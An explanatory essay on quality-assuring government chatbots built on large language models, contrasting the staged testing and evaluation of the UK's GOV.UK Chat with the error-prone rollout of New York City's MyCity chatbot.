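# Whether a government chatbot built on a large language model can be quality-assured before release

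## How a government chatbot answers, and what quality assurance would have to show

Governments have begun to answer questions about tax, benefits, housing and business rules through chatbots built on large language models. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text. They write answers piece by piece, choosing each piece from a set of probabilities. Britain runs a chatbot of this kind, GOV.UK Chat, and New York City ran another, MyCity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists MyCity's illegal advice to businesses among the failures of AI systems that had looked capable in internal assessments.

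Quality assurance means showing that a product does what it should. Much of this work has to happen before a chatbot is released, because no official reads an answer before the citizen does. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) therefore asks departments to "fully test the product before deployment" and to keep checking the live tool afterwards.

How well a good answer in testing predicts the answers later users will get depends on how the chatbot produced it. Some users will ask the tester's question in the same words, others will word it differently, and many will ask something the tester never thought of.

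### One question through the system

GOV.UK Chat can serve as the typical case because its builders have published much of its design. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first fetches relevant pages and the model then writes an answer from them. The transparency record *GOV.UK Chat*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, gives the sample question "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR is the reference number the tax authority uses to identify a taxpayer.

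Ordinary code, rather than a language model, first scans the question for patterns typical of personal data. It treats sixteen digits in a row as a card number, and text with an @ in the middle and no spaces as an email address. If the code finds such a pattern, the system rejects the question and informs the user.

Two further steps do rely on a language model. One is a guardrail, a separate check that blocks some questions or answers. According to the technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the model returns a pass or a fail on whether the user is trying to jailbreak the system, that is, to push it outside its intended use. The other is a router, which sorts questions by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice, or a genuine question that GOV.UK content can answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the model picks a response strategy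 from a predefined set based on how it interprets the user's intent, rather than following a fixed decision path. The router should classify the UTR question as a genuine question. A request for personal advice may instead lead to an abstention, which means declining to answer, asking for missing facts, or passing the user to a person or page.

The system then searches for relevant passages from GOV.UK. The site holds more than 700,000 pages, but the builders filter out whole classes of page, mainly those likely to contain personal data. This left about 100,000 pages in October 2025, which they split at the headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. A separate model turns each chunk and the user's question into long lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Someone who writes "tax number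 for the self-employed" can therefore reach the same guidance as someone who writes "UTR". A further layer re-ranks the results, with weights for document type so that current and authoritative pages rank higher.

Every later step depends on what the search fetched. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* notes that the content covers general guidance but leaves out the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, so a rule that appears only in a manual never reaches the model. The search index also changes each time a department publishes or updates a page, so the same question may draw on different text a week later.

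The system then gives the model the question, the chunks with their page descriptions and headings, and a standing set of instructions called the system prompt. These instructions tell the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance and to cite what it used. According to DSIT, the system "requests" that the model ignore its training data. It can only request this, because the software has no way to turn the training off. The builders therefore measure whether answers follow the fetched pages. They call this groundedness, and it is one of their six evaluation criteria.

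The model generates its answer one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software picks one. If the answer so far reads "You can register", the model might give "online" a probability of 70 percent, "by" 20 percent and "for" 10 percent (the figures are invented). The model computes the next probabilities from the text so far, including the piece just picked, so one different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. Most of the possible answers give the same advice in other words, but a few may give a wrong deadline or leave out a condition.

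Before the user gets an answer, an output guardrail uses a separate call to a language model to check it against a numbered list of rules. The model either clears the answer or returns the numbers of the rules the answer broke. The rules cover areas such as personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal. The team adopted this check in July 2024. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, had exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions to the model could fix, according to its design note *Output guardrails* (2024). The note also lists false positives, where the guardrail blocks an acceptable answer, as a drawback.

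The user receives a short text, links to the pages it is based on and a reminder to check it. Government Digital Service (2024) presented a "check this answer" feature in response to hallucination, its term for when the system presents incorrect information as fact. The links help only users who follow them, and users who receive a clear and confident reply have less reason to do so.

### Why the answer varies, and what testers cannot read

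The system is non-deterministic, so it can give different outputs for the same input, most obviously because it picks words from probabilities. Developers can often reduce this randomness through a setting called temperature, but Anthropic, which supplies the model behind GOV.UK Chat, warns in its developer documentation that even at a temperature of zero the results "will not be fully deterministic", because of how the computers carry out the calculation. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that AI systems able to solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Those tasks were multi-step jobs such as web research and airline customer service, which leave more room for variation than a question about a UTR. Even so, the result means that developers cannot simply set the temperature to zero and treat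 the chatbot as ordinary software.

The chatbot's behaviour can also vary before and after it writes an answer, because the jailbreak check, the router and the output guardrail are model calls too. A tester at the consumer organisation Which? repeatedly asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. At first the chatbot replied that it could not give advice or could not answer. On the third attempt, it replied that the response had not met the content guidelines. Most likely, the router rejected the question on the earlier attempts but let it through on the third, and the output guardrail then blocked the answer the model wrote.

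The builders of such a system can inspect much of it, although people often call it a black box. They can log which chunks the search fetched, what route the question took and which guardrail fired. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline because the search returned an outdated page, they can see this in the log. The language model itself is the opaque part. Testers can see the text that went in and the text that came out, but they cannot tell from these why the model wrote a wrong sentence from the right page. The British team did not train the model and uses it as supplied. Its engineers can ask the model to explain a guardrail verdict, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what caused the verdict.

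This makes errors hard to diagnose and repair. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that when a test fails, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause is a genuine defect, chance variation in the output, a condition in the environment or some mixture of these. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but the usual remedy for a chatbot's error is to change its instructions, search or model, which also affects how it answers every other question. The Government Digital Service therefore rules out fixes aimed at particular queries, because the guidance runs to hundreds of thousands of pages and an improvement has to work across all of it.

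### What quality assurance means for ordinary software

Ordinary software testing starts from a specification, which states what the program must do. The tester derives inputs and expected outputs from it, runs the program and compares the results. Each test either passes or fails, and anyone who repeats it gets the same result. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a framework for testers across the British public sector, gives the example of a rule that makes a person eligible for support if their income is below £20,000 and their savings are below £5,000. The tester tries someone who meets both conditions, someone who meets only one, someone who meets neither, and someone whose income is exactly £20,000. According to the framework, testing gives near-certainty for rules of this kind and statistical confidence for trained models.

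A handful of cases can give near-certainty about millions of possible applicants, partly because the program always gives the same answer to the same input, and partly because the tester knows how the rule works. The program compares the income with a threshold, so it will treat £14,000 just as it treats £15,000, and one case can stand for thousands. The program's behaviour can change only at the boundaries, so the tester checks those.

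Most of this is unavailable when testing a chatbot. No specification lists the right reply to every question a citizen might type. The guidance on GOV.UK is the nearest thing to one, but it is written for readers, so someone has to judge whether a given answer is faithful to it. There is also no single expected output, because many wordings are equally correct. Testers can write a reference answer, which experts have agreed is correct, but a grader (the person or program that decides whether an answer is acceptable) must then decide whether a differently worded reply means the same thing. Results are not reliably repeatable either. Huo and colleagues point out that a test may pass in one run (one asking of one question, producing one answer) and fail in the next with no change to the system.

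Arguably, the most important loss is that testers can no longer rely on one case to represent similar ones. If the chatbot correctly tells someone with an income of £15,000 that they qualify, no line of code guarantees that it will do the same for someone with £14,000, or for someone who mentions a lodger in the same sentence. It usually will, but testers have to find out by trying. With conventional software, testers can also measure how much of the program their tests have exercised, such as the share of its statements that ran. Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted equivalent exists for AI agents, systems in which a language model also uses tools and takes actions, and that practitioners rely on project-specific judgement to decide when they have tested enough.

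Some of the old method still applies. The check for card numbers is an ordinary rule, so testers can verify it exactly. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a blog post from Britain's Central Digital and Data Office, divides the job into testing the whole system, including its infrastructure and interfaces, and evaluating the model inside it. For the model, the usual replacement for a pass or a fail is a release criterion, which is a condition set in advance that test results must meet before the public gets access. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a set of release criteria for one company's marketing assistant. A new version went ahead only if, among other things, it handled at least 80 percent of test cases without fault and passed at least 95 percent of safety tests. A result below 70 percent of any target meant immediate rejection.

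### Good results, and the absence of bad ones

A high score on a fair test supports the claim that a chatbot usually gives good results. It does not establish that the chatbot consistently avoids bad ones, because that claim covers every question people will ask and every run of each question. A version that meets an 80 percent threshold may fail one case in five, and the score is the same whether those failures are trivial or disastrous.

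The statement a government needs depends on the property being tested. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) distinguish judging a single run from judging many runs of the same input, and argue that the rule for combining runs should vary with the requirement. A politeness requirement might pass if most runs are polite, while a strict requirement passes only if no run violates it. Their example of a strict requirement is a data format, but "never tell someone entitled to a benefit that they are not" seems to belong in the same group.

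Bad results come in two kinds, and a test that finds one kind easily can miss the other. A random failure is a wrong answer that appears in some runs of a question and not in others. Imagine that people ask when they must register for self-assessment after starting to let out a flat. In nineteen runs out of twenty the chatbot gives the right date, 5 October, and in the twentieth it gives 31 January, which is a deadline for something else. A consistent failure is a wrong or misleading answer that a question, or a whole class of questions, gets in all or nearly all runs. Imagine that people buying a flat in Glasgow ask how much stamp duty they will pay. Scotland has its own tax on property purchases, but the search always ranks the page for England highest, and the chatbot calculates the English tax every time. (Both cases are invented.)

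Average accuracy doesn't distinguish a chatbot that occasionally gets any question wrong from one that always gets the same questions wrong. Suppose two chatbots are tested on 1,000 questions. The first answers each question correctly in 95 percent of runs. The second always answers 950 of them correctly and the other 50 wrongly. Both score 95 percent. Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure that tells them apart. For each question, the tester finds the share of runs that succeed, $\hat{p}$, computes $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, and averages the results over all questions. A question answered correctly half the time contributes 0, and one answered always correctly or always wrongly contributes 1. The first chatbot scores $(2 \times 0.95 - 1)^2 = 0.81$. The second scores 1, although it misleads everyone who asks one of the 50 questions it gets wrong. A tester therefore has to measure both consistency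 and correctness.

Repeating a question will eventually expose a random failure. It won't expose a consistent one, because every run gives the same wrong answer, and that agreement may even reassure the tester. To find the Glasgow error, someone has to think of asking about Scotland and know that the answer is wrong. Random failures can affect anyone who asks, while a consistent failure affects everyone in a particular situation, and they may have no other sign that something is wrong.

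People disagree about whether testing before release can deal with both kinds of failure, and four views have wide support. Some hold that a chatbot is fit for release if experts grade a large and realistic set of its answers and the error rate stays under an agreed limit. Others hold that no testing is enough, because the possible questions are endless and nobody can inspect the model, so good results on one set of questions cannot rule out serious failures on others. A third group would first restrict the chatbot's topics or its freedom of wording until testers can cover what is left. A fourth holds that assurance has to continue after release for as long as the chatbot is in use, because the model, the source pages and the public's questions all keep changing.

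## The view that sampling is enough

People who think testing before release is enough compare the chatbot with human advisers, who also make mistakes. Two advisers on a government tax or benefits helpline may answer the same question differently, as may one adviser on two different days, and nobody can look inside an adviser's head to see why. A helpline manager copes by listening to a sample of calls, counting the bad answers, retraining staff and deciding whether the service is good enough to keep open. Supporters of this view argue that a chatbot can sensibly be managed the same way. They consider it unreasonable to demand proof that a chatbot will never be wrong, because no human adviser could provide it.

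Sampling also suits a system that testers cannot inspect, because the method does not depend on how the system produces its answers. Suppose testers draw 1,000 questions at random from those that real users ask, put each to the chatbot once, and find 900 good answers. They can estimate that such users get a good answer about 90% of the time, without knowing anything about the model. The chatbot's non-determinism has little effect on this estimate, because the unlucky runs that testers catch and those they miss roughly even out over 1,000 questions.

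Supporters can also argue that delaying release could leave people worse off. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) cites a finding by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, that 54 percent of adults say they use AI tools, up from 31 percent a year earlier. If the government doesn't offer a chatbot, many of these people will put their tax questions to a consumer one, and others will phone. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, says that some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. A chatbot with a known and modest error rate may well be better than what people would use without it.

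GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented example of this approach. The Government Digital Service, which builds it, accepts that "no LLM application is completely foolproof", so it has repeatedly tested the chatbot on real users, graded a sample of the answers and changed the system.

### Three pilots

The team built its first prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the first three phases were internal and included an exercise in which colleagues from across government tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase. In the fifth, the team invited 1,000 people to a private pilot.

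This version ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It handled GOV.UK content a page at a time and failed to answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for the model. Of the 157 people in the survey results, nearly 70 percent found the responses useful and just under 65 percent were satisfied. Experts who graded a sample of answers for accuracy and completeness were less positive. The team concluded that the answers did not reach the highest level of accuracy, which is needed for a site like GOV.UK, but it published no percentage. It also found a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Supporters of sampling can fairly cite this pilot as evidence, because the test gave a disappointing result and the team reworked the chatbot instead of releasing it.

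The pilot also showed that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The team redesigned the introductory screens to present errors as a limitation of all generative AI. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that just under 80 percent of participants in later research understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. That was a large improvement, although the team had worded the question differently before.

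The second pilot, on the GOV.UK website, began in November 2024 and was far larger. The chatbot now used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 30 business support pages linked to it, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. DSIT (2024) warned that the chatbot would probably still give some wrong answers and said the trial would guide further improvements and larger tests before any decision on a wider rollout.

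Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. The team reviewed and scored 419 conversations and 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, or roughly one answer in 22. Most of its other research looked at how people used the chatbot. In 99 usability tests, each participant attempted five timed tasks. Another 15 people kept diaries for a week, and the team analysed 576 survey responses and the paths of 4,764 user journeys. The team found that some users phrased their questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence, and that some of them got no answer at all, so it enabled the chatbot to ask a clarifying question.

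By the third pilot, in October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had replaced OpenAI's model. The team gave a test version of the GOV.UK iPhone app to 641 people, who asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. The team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions (those covered by GOV.UK guidance). That was half of all the questions asked, a much larger share than in the web pilot.

The more accurate models were slower, so the team also showed 144 people answers at four speeds. Satisfaction rose when answers came faster, but the team put accuracy first and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds.

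In the follow-up survey, 73 percent of app users found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. The team lists only 45 survey responses for this pilot, which fits those percentages (33 and 29 people). Both figures are very close to those from 2023, when the experts had judged the answers inadequate. So few replies are weak evidence, but they suggest that user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the answers are right. Users came to the chatbot because they did not know the answer, so many could not have spotted a mistake.

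### How the team judges an answer

The team settled on six criteria. The failures in this table are invented, and all concern the question of how to apply for a UTR, the taxpayer's reference number.

| Criterion | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the GOV.UK passages that the search fetched | It adds a step that appears in none of the passages |
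| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains what a UTR is but not how to get one |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives the wrong deadline |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details | It omits something the applicant must have to hand |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It gives the right form on one day and the wrong form on the next |
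| Reputational safety | The answer contains nothing inappropriate or embarrassing | It comments on a party's tax policy |

A chatbot's answer can be grounded but wrong, for example when the search fetches an outdated page and the model summarises it faithfully. If the model instead supplies a correct deadline from its training data, the answer is accurate but ungrounded. Scoring groundedness and factual accuracy separately helps the team see whether it needs to repair the search or the writing.

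The Government Digital Service says it combines automated, manual and live evaluation. The automated tests are the easiest to repeat, so the team uses them to try out changes. Its public testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, takes a test set of inputs with expected outputs, generates the chatbot's output for each input and compares the two. Each task tests one component. For the router, the expected output is a label such as "greetings", so a program can count matches and mismatches exactly.

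For whole answers, the test set pairs each question with an "ideal answer", and a model grader scores the chatbot's reply. The scores include relevance, groundedness, factual precision and factual recall, according to DSIT. In their usual sense, precision is the share of the facts in the reply that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the reference answer that the reply contains. Suppose the reference answer holds five facts. The chatbot states four, of which three match the reference and one is false. Then

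$$\text{precision} = \tfrac{3}{4} = 75\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \tfrac{3}{5} = 60\%.$$

A reply that states only one true fact has perfect precision but poor recall, so a team that looked only at precision would reward a chatbot for leaving things out. The tool's instructions mention Amazon's Nova models as graders, so at least some of the grading may come from a different family of models from the one that writes the answers, though this alone does not make the grades reliable.

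In the manual pillar, content designers and subject experts from the unit and other departments grade sampled answers against a quality framework to measure how the system usually performs. DSIT says this grading produces the performance estimates that go to colleagues and decision-makers. The manual pillar also includes red teaming, in which testers look for the worst the system can do. The team carried this out with two other government bodies, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute.

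The live pillar covers the chatbot in use. Software continuously tracks its performance and flags possible problems for a person to review. The system keeps questions and answers for 12 months, so reviewers can go back to them. Little is public about how the flagging works. The public entry for *govuk-chat-monitoring*, a code repository for identifying "unintended responses", shows only that its documentation is private.

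The team used all this to decide which changes to keep. It tried several models for the search, added the re-ranking layer and rewrote the instructions to the model. Each change was supposed to improve scores on at least one of the six criteria without harming the others. This rule prevents some easy ways of raising a score. For instance, a chatbot that declined every difficult question would make fewer mistakes, but its answer rate would fall.

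### What the 90 percent measures

The Government Digital Service reported in March 2026 that accuracy had risen from 76 percent at the team's earliest benchmark to 90 percent across all topics. The test is demanding, since assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Answers that fail often address some parts of the question and omit others, so the remaining 10 percent are not all false statements. Some of these omissions will be harmless, but others may include the one condition that would have changed the advice.

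The other headline figure is the answer rate, which is 88 percent for in-scope questions. If both figures apply to the same mix of questions and the accuracy figure covers only answered questions, then of every 100 people who ask something GOV.UK covers, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The inaccurate answers matter more than the missing ones because someone who gets no answer can still search the site or phone.

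Most of the rise from 76 to 90 percent is probably real. The models improved a great deal over the period, and the team could check each change against fixed test sets. But this is not a controlled comparison, because the users changed along with the system, from people reading business guidance on the website to iPhone owners trying out an app. The second group may have asked easier questions. The team has not said when it measured the 76 percent, or whether it used the same grading rules for both figures. It says it assesses answers with a combination of subject experts and automated tools, but does not say how many of the 1,338 answers from the app pilot a person read.

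The government's comparisons with other systems are vaguer still. In October 2025 DSIT described the chatbot as "beating industry standards". Five months later the Government Digital Service called its accuracy "in line with industry benchmarks" and higher than that of widely used consumer assistants on government questions. Neither named the benchmarks or gave the competitors' scores. The comparison with consumer assistants matters a good deal because the argument that waiting does harm depends on the government's chatbot being better than the ones people already use.

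The team counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot during the web and app pilots, and reports that its guardrails stopped all of them. Undetected attempts would not be in that count. DSIT notes that the AI Security Institute and a separate security check both found the system resilient overall, but also found it impossible to guarantee that every attempt would fail.

### From the pilots to the launch

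In December 2025, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) announced the decision to release the chatbot on the basis of the web and app pilots, first in the app and later across the website. In February 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government had done to assess the chatbot's accuracy. The minister's reply of 9 March, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), referred to "structured user testing and independent evaluation" but gave no figures. The 90 percent figure appeared a week later. The government's published accounts name outside partners for the security work, but for accuracy they mention only experts from the unit itself and other departments.

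On 26 March 2026 the team made the chatbot available in the app without publicity. This soft launch was a sensible step for anyone who relies on sampling, because the people in the pilots had agreed to take part in a test, and those in the web pilot had come from business pages. The team could now observe ordinary app users, who asked mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. By mid-May more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and Government Digital Service reported "the same level of performance" as in the latest pilot. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* took this to mean that accuracy had matched the 90 percent benchmark. Government Digital Service did not say how many of the 15,000 answers it had graded or how it had chosen them, and it appears to have published no newer accuracy figure.

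The public launch followed on 14 May 2026. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* quotes two claims that Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government and data, had already made to *The Times*. He said the chatbot had been "tested to essentially destruction" and was "much more accurate than the human ...". The first claim fits the red teaming, in which people tried to break the system. It fits the accuracy testing less well, because the team graded answers to questions that people happened to ask. That shows how the chatbot usually performs but gives little information about where it breaks down.

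As for the second claim, the unit has published no comparison with human advisers. The closest evidence comes from the web pilot, where DSIT reports that the chatbot was faster and easier to use than browsing GOV.UK and comparable to the site's search. That finding concerns convenience rather than accuracy.

### What the published figures leave out

A reader who fully accepts the argument for sampling would still want to see more of the sample. DSIT says the test sets are "not publicly available at present". There can be a good reason to withhold them, because later models may train on public test questions and score well from memory. Publication is still possible. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) introduces 22,066 questions and answers based on GOV.UK text, intended for release so that others can measure how well language models handle such questions. The unit could also publish a few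 hundred graded examples from an old test set and keep the current one private.

No such reason applies to a breakdown by topic, and the unit has not published one. Accuracy could differ widely between subjects and still average 90 percent. As a hypothetical example, if a third of the questions were about tax and the chatbot got 80 percent of those right, it would need only 95 percent on the rest to reach that average. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, by LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, suggests that accuracy is lower on tax questions, though its sample was much smaller.

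The unit also has not reported accuracy by severity, meaning how much harm a wrong answer does to someone who acts on it. Public Sector Network points out that a 90 percent result does not show whether the remaining weaknesses fall on trivial questions or on ones that affect a person's tax, payments or visa. The assessors were already reading the answers, so recording the likely harm beside each error would have added little work.

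The team also reports no figures for agreement between repeated runs, although reliability is one of its six criteria. It may have measured this internally, but without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the 10 percent of inaccurate answers are mostly random or mostly consistent failures.

The unit has also not said what score would have stopped the launch. The sampling view calls for a limit agreed in advance, like the written thresholds for Maiorano's marketing assistant. The British team clearly had some standard in 2023, when it judged its first answers not accurate enough, but it has never published a figure. If the team set no limit before the pilots, it had to decide whether 90 percent was enough after seeing that score.

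## The view that no testing is enough

Some critics would object to GOV.UK Chat even if the team had published every missing figure and set its limit in advance. They think a generator of plausible text is the wrong tool for questions where correctness matters, whatever its test scores. One such critic is Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In *Risks of using “generative AI” for information access*, Bender (2024) says search engines help people find information that other people have produced, but objects to systems that generate the "information" themselves, because a language model captures which words tend to occur together and is not a reliable source of facts. Bender and Shah argue in *All-knowing machines are a fantasy* that such models "remain unsuitable as sources of knowledge", however fluent they are.

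The chatbot's language model writes true and false sentences by the same process of picking likely words. Critics therefore argue that 900 correct test answers don't justify assuming that the chatbot knows the rules, as a human adviser would, or expecting it to cope with the next question. If they are right, a good test result is weaker evidence of reliability than a tester may think.

Others object because of what is at stake for each user. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, accepts an error rate of a few percent when a model sorts 100,000 pieces of legislation and the reader wants only the gist. In an interview that Nieman Lab republished, he said a chatbot is different because each conversation has to be accurate for the person having it, and that reaching 100 percent accuracy is "almost impossible".

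Retrieval partly addresses Bender's objection, because the model rewords an official page that the user can open. But New York City officials made the same point about their chatbot, MyCity, which became the critics' main example.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams presented New York City's chatbot on 16 October 2023, although the city's auditors date its launch to September. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages for business owners. According to the transcript, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023), Adams said that restricting it to these pages would ensure "the accurate and correct information". Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, demonstrated it with one question about how to start a restaurant and called the result revolutionary. The chief technology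 officer said the city had "used the business community to make sure that it was right", referring to the whole business site.

Little evidence of testing before the launch has emerged. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The city had written release criteria for speed, such as an average page response time of under three seconds, but the auditors cite no comparable threshold for correct answers.

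The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the chatbot five months after its launch and published its findings on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. The table shows three of those findings and one on the minimum wage from Reuters' *NYC defends AI chatbot that advised businesses to break laws* (2024).

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
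| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour from 2024 |

Rosalind Black, the housing director at a legal aid organisation, then tested the chatbot and found more errors, including answers that landlords could lock out tenants and that there were no limits on rent. In *New York City's AI chatbot*, Offenhartz (2024) reported for the Associated Press that it also told users that employers could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that restaurants could serve cheese a rat had bitten. All these people chose their own questions, so their results cannot be used to estimate an overall error rate.

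The chatbot also gave different people different answers. One reporter at The Markup asked about vouchers and got the correct answer, that landlords must accept them. Ten colleagues then asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. Quartz got the right answer on rental assistance but a wrong one on tips. A tester who asked about vouchers only once could have got the correct answer and passed the chatbot on that question. Asking several times would almost certainly have revealed the error.

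Adams acknowledged on 2 April that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas", but kept it online. He argued that any technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks". An adviser to the mayor compared it to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible". Adams agreed with the critics that testing before release cannot find all the faults, but he drew the opposite conclusion and let the public find them. A restaurant owner who kept the staff's tips on the chatbot's advice would have suffered the consequences. Anyone who knew the city's employment and housing law could have found these particular faults in an afternoon, without a public trial.

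The city responded by adding warnings to the chatbot's page, which now described it as a beta product and told visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*. The chatbot also began to decline more questions. On 11 April it gave no answer about vouchers, where it had earlier given a wrong one, as the property site Brick Underground found in *We asked NYC’s chatbot our real estate questions*.

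In March 2025 the city nevertheless extended the chatbot to general city services. The auditors later asked it whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from the property line. It first replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. The city's reports from that summer showed that the chatbot had declined questions about trash collection, business licences and the name of the current mayor.

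The city still claimed an accuracy of over 95 percent. The auditors found that the city had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions asked. They recalculated the figure for August 2025 as between 84.8 and 92.7 percent, which is close to the 90 percent reported for GOV.UK Chat. The two teams may have graded very differently, so the chatbots may not be equally good, but the comparison supports the critics' suspicion of headline scores. The city's report also recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some by asking a few questions.

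Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

MyCity is good evidence that a government can release a bad chatbot without noticing, but much weaker evidence that testing could not have caught the problem, because the city seems to have tested so little. It was also an early system, and the first version of GOV.UK Chat, from the same year, was much weaker than later ones. The case against testing therefore needs arguments that would also apply to a competent team with a modern model, and critics offer four.

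### The possible questions are endless

Citizens can ask about any combination of circumstances in any words. Suppose the right answer depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a person, such as whether they rent, employ anyone or have children. That gives 2<sup>20</sup>, or just over a million, different situations, each of which can be worded in many ways. At MyCity, the auditors got a detailed answer when they asked about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but no useful answer for a "kid 5 year old". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result.

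ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article from Singapore's Civil Service College, concludes that officials should worry if a model does badly in tests before release, but that good results cannot make them confident about how it will perform in use. This claim mainly concerns models that summarise documents, where a good summary depends on what the reader needs it for. The article is more optimistic about looking up information, which is closer to what a government chatbot does, and says that officials can measure and reduce the errors there.

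A tester can estimate how often users get good answers even though the supply of possible questions is endless. MyCity's failures were not hard to find among those questions, since they concerned well-known rules and appeared in answers to plain questions. The argument does show that testing cannot support the stronger claim that no serious error remains anywhere.

Research on newer models suggests that such errors remain. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, compared models' answers to questions about public services with official sources and found them generally accurate, but with a "long tail" of significantly wrong ones. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* (2026) reports that the models rarely indicated that they lacked an answer, and that quality varied most on specialised or less common questions. A random sample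 of users' questions contains few of these. The researchers tested general-purpose models, none of them the strongest available at the time, so the result is weak evidence of how often a chatbot built on official pages would fail.

### Fluent answers hide errors from testers

A conventional program often fails visibly, with a crash or an absurd number, but a language model's wrong answers usually look like its right ones. Brick Underground asked MyCity whether landlords must provide heat. The chatbot correctly gave the heating season, the daytime hours and the daytime temperature, but it gave the overnight minimum as 55°F when the temperature outside falls below 40°F. The actual minimum is 62°F, regardless of the outside temperature. A tester who checked only the first half of the answer would have had good reason to trust the rest. Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told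 Brick Underground that a model's "expressed confidence is not aligned with the actual confidence".

The launch event shows how easily an audience can accept such an answer. Kim praised the reply about restaurants for being specific and having everything in one place, qualities he could see without knowing whether it listed the right licences.

But people who knew the rules noticed the errors. Black recognised the false statements about housing, and business owners reported errors to their trade association. Fluent wording misleads testers who judge an answer by how it reads, so a team can have experts write the reference answers before anyone sees the chatbot's. This makes testing slower and more expensive, and it works only where the experts know the right answer.

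### A found error has no line of code to correct

Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered when Reuters asked what was causing MyCity's errors and how to fix them. The city promised to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week. By that Friday, Entrepreneur found that the chatbot answered some of The Markup's questions correctly but still gave the minimum wage as $15. Critics would expect this if a team can suppress the errors that people report but cannot fix their cause. By 2025, the restrictions were also making the chatbot refuse questions it was built to answer. A test that finds an error achieves less than it would for ordinary software if the team cannot properly remove the error.

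Soma's experience is evidence against this view. He built a similarly designed chatbot for a video lesson, asked it some of the same questions, including ones about landlords, and got accurate answers. MyCity got so many basic facts wrong that he doubted whether the city's documents had been loaded at all. If he is right, the cause was an ordinary engineering fault that someone could have found and fixed. He was guessing as an outsider, and a few accurate answers do not prove that his own chatbot was reliable. But they do show that using a language model did not make the wrong answers unavoidable.

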